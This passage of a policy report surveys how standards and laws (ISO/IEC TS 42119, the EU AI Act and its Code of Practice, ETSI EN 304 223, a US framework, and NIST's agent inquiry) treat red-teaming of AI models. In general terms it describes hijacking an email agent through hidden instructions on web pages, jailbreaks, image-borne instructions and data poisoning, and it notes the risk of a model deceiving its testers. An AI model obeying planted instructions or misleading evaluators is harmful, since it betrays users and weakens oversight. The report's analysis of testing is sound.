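| Organisational testing | Maintain a policy for all projects | The developer decides that every major release needs a red team |
| Strategy and planning | Identify risks, choose methods and set completion criteria | The team chooses 20 hijacking scenarios and a time limit for each |
| Monitoring and control | Compare progress with the plan and adjust | The team spends more time on a scenario where attacks are starting to work |
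| Design and implementation | Write test cases with inputs and expected results | Testers write web pages with hidden instructions and state what the agent should do |
| Environment and data | Set up and maintain the place where tests run | The team builds a fake mailbox and freezes the model version |
| Execution | Run the tests and compare actual with expected results | Testers repeat each attack and check whether mail left the mailbox |
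| Incident reporting | Investigate and report unexpected results | The report gives the planted text, the agent's actions and the success rate |
| Completion | Archive the tests, clean up and record lessons | The team keeps the attacks for retesting and deletes the planted pages |

(An "incident" here is any result that needs investigation, so most test incidents are not control incidents in NIST's sense.)

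The process fits the agent well, and anyone who has used the Japanese guide would recognise most of it. It also supports unscripted testing, which a red team needs to follow up a surprising reply.

Completion criteria are harder to transfer. The standard on test design, 29119-4, defines coverage as the number of items tested divided by the number of items identified. If a payment form accepts amounts from £1 to £10,000, a tester can try one amount that is too small, one that is acceptable and one that is too large, and report 100% coverage of those three groups. That figure is informative because the program should treat every amount in a group the same way.

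A red team could likewise list five harms, four languages and six ways to disguise a request, test all 120 combinations and report 100% coverage. But two prompts in the same combination may get different replies, and the tests don't cover disguises missing from the list. The team should publish the list with the percentage.

Part 2 of the AI series, TS 42119-2, explains how to apply 29119 to AI. Testers choose tests based on a system's risks. The document includes specialist tests for data quality and AI models, specialist coverage measures and an example risk assessment. The data tests could help the developer of the example model look for poisoned training data. The contents list has no heading for red teaming, which ISO/IEC leave to Part 7.

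### Tests without a single right answer

To decide whether a test has passed, testers need a source of information about the correct result, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle is often a specification. For example, a payment program's specification might require it to refuse a £150 transfer from an account holding £100 and leave the balance unchanged. The tester writes down this expected result before the test and compares it with what happens.

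A general-purpose model often has a range of acceptable behaviour, so a tester can describe the limits of a good reply but can't write out the exact reply to expect. For example, if a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a good reply could list the combinations, explain what to do after an accident or recommend keeping all such products apart, in any of thousands of wordings. A refusal would be unhelpful, and advice on producing as much toxic gas as possible would be dangerous.

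Agents are easier to test in this respect. If the email agent encounters a planted instruction to forward a user's mail, no mail should leave the mailbox. A program can check this regardless of how the agent words its reply.

Testers can sometimes check a chat model by comparing its replies with one another, a method called metamorphic testing. They might make the same harmful request in English and in Welsh and expect the model to refuse equally often. A large difference reveals a fault even if nobody has defined the perfect refusal. But a model that answers the request every time in both languages would pass, so testers still need to judge whether the replies are harmful.

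An expected result can also be a limit on failures across many attempts. For example, a test plan might allow at most two harmful replies in 500 independent attempts with a fixed set of attacks. A model that fails on 0.2% of attempts would pass about 92% of the time, and one that fails on 1% would still pass about 12% of the time. A committee could publish these error rates and require more attempts if they were too high.

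The judge would also have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, even a perfect model would nearly always fail.

### A second specification, for text systems

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers systems that generate text from text prompts. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft. The proposal treats safety as part of quality and recommends combining red teaming with benchmarks because the two have different strengths.

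The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It excludes data poisoning and model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data. A red team following Part 8 would try the jailbreak disguised as a novel but would not plant false invoices in the training data. Because the specification is for text systems, it also seems to exclude harmful instructions hidden in an image, which worked against a model in one of Microsoft's tests.

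The stated reason for the limit is that governments and companies mostly red-team this way. That is probably true, and it fits what the Carnegie Mellon comparison found in research papers. But common practice is a weak reason to limit a standard, because attackers can use other methods.

ISO/IEC also want results to be comparable and reproducible, yet the proposal rules out specific quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is reasonable because the right number depends on the risk and would soon go out of date. But one company could conform after sending 50 prompts and another after sending 50,000, and their success rates would not be comparable. The drafters could solve this without setting a minimum by requiring each company to report how many attempts it made, how it chose them and how large a failure rate the test could have missed.

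### Adversarial testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a short piece of text. If the example model had 200 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold.

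Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how long the testing should last, who should do it or what result the model must achieve. The EU's rules for testing banks, by contrast, require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks and specify how many years of experience the testers need.

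Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model, so red-teaming only a finished product may not be enough. If Part 7 turns out to cover mainly systems, a developer that follows it fully could still have to do more to comply with the Act.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act and is much more detailed than the Act itself. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They may use red teaming, among other methods such as benchmarks and trials that measure how much a model helps people perform tasks.

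The Code also addresses several problems that red teams have encountered. Signatories must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. They must give evaluation teams enough time, and the Code gives 20 working days as an example of what is usually adequate. They must also use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Signatories also commit not to retaliate legally against independent researchers who test in good faith and follow the disclosure policy, much as Longpre and colleagues had proposed.

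The Code adds conditions for good testing but no common pass mark, because each developer still sets its own limits for acceptable risk. Signing is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must show the European Commission by other means that it complies.

The testing duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers over these models started a year later. For the first year, a developer that skipped adversarial testing was breaking the law without risking a fine. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

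### "Standardised protocols" before there is a standard

The Act refers to "standardised protocols", but ISO/IEC haven't finished writing theirs. If the phrase covered only protocols that a recognised standards body had approved for red teaming foundation models, developers would have none to use.

At the other extreme, a protocol could count as standardised if a company wrote it down and used it the same way on every model. This would help the company compare its own releases. But each developer would design the tests for its own models, and a regulator couldn't compare results across companies.

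A more sensible reading is that developers should use methods and tools that other organisations also use and can inspect, such as AgentDojo, the simulated environment for testing agent hijacking. The Act lets developers rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption of compliance. An ISO/IEC specification doesn't automatically become a harmonised standard.

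The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" is also hard to satisfy, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, as CAISI found with the upgraded Claude model. A protocol could avoid this by specifying how much time and model access testers get and how results are judged and reported, while leaving testers free to invent attacks.

### ETSI's standard for AI security

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has already completed a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, it requires security testing before an AI system's release and expects operators to test again before they deploy it. The tests should cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information, as well as whether the system works as intended. (HackerOne sells AI red teaming, so it has an interest in describing the requirement as a broad one.)

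This suits a product that two companies build together. The developer would test the example model before release, and the insurer would test its help desk before opening it to customers. The insurer could not easily argue that the developer's tests were sufficient. ETSI also encourages, but does not require, the use of independent testers with relevant expertise.

An outsider could verify that both companies had run a test, but the quality of the tests would be harder to judge, because a duty to examine behaviour under adversarial conditions doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. The standard is therefore closer to a duty to cover a list of topics than to a full method. HackerOne also stresses that testing should continue after launch, which at least addresses models that change every few weeks.

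### The unpublished US framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified benchmarking process for measuring the hacking abilities of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

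The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. According to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the aim is to measure what a model could do in an attack. Testing whether the email agent resists hijacking would require a different test.

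A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the framework itself, but the official said the government still didn't have to "broadcast" it. The following day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller companies met officials to review it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

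The framework states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so any testing of an open model would have to influence the developer before release. The full text was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, and on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*.

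Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing their release. A developer that knows this may not feel free to decline a voluntary test, which helps explain Conner's description.

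It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from the hacking tasks, but those reasons don't apply to the whole framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified and publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations already works like this. It measures danger only crudely, but the developer of the example model can calculate it without a security clearance.

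The American threshold also determines only whether a model is covered. The order doesn't specify what result would make a covered model safe to release.

### What NIST heard about agents

In January 2026, NIST asked for information on how to assess the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. It asked which methods work during development, how to detect incidents after deployment, and what documents model developers should give to companies that build agents with their models. The request excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so it was relevant to the example model's email agent but not to a subscriber who wants a recipe for poison.

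The request did not prescribe any tests, but respondents described what they thought was missing. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a CVE-like database of AI vulnerabilities and an extension of MITRE's ATLAS. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal incident rules don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

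Princeton researchers asked for protocols to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic for rare failures, an agent would have to complete about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure to support the lower figure, and about 300,000 for the higher one. Even then, the result would apply only to ordinary use, because attackers look for tasks on which the agent fails.

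In May, NIST published its own summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents also wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. October's incident practices and November's draft attack taxonomy partly address these points, but neither sets a required red-team test for agents.

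The table compares what these documents ask of a developer.

| Document | Method | Result to reach | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | A general process for testing AI, based on 29119 | None common to all systems | Only for those who claim conformity |
| TS 42119-7 (unfinished) | Guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting red teaming | None in the published scope | None |
| TS 42119-8 (unfinished) | Objectives for assessing text systems, without fixed quantities | None in the proposal | Only for those who claim conformity |
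| EU AI Act | "Standardised protocols", none of them named | No test score | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Conditions for good evaluations, with examples of methods | Risk limits that each developer sets | Yes, for signatories |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Kinds of behaviour to examine | No common success rate | Only for those who claim conformity |
| US voluntary framework | A classified benchmark | A classified threshold for coverage, with no public pass mark | None |
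| NIST's request on agents | None; it asks for suggestions | None | None |
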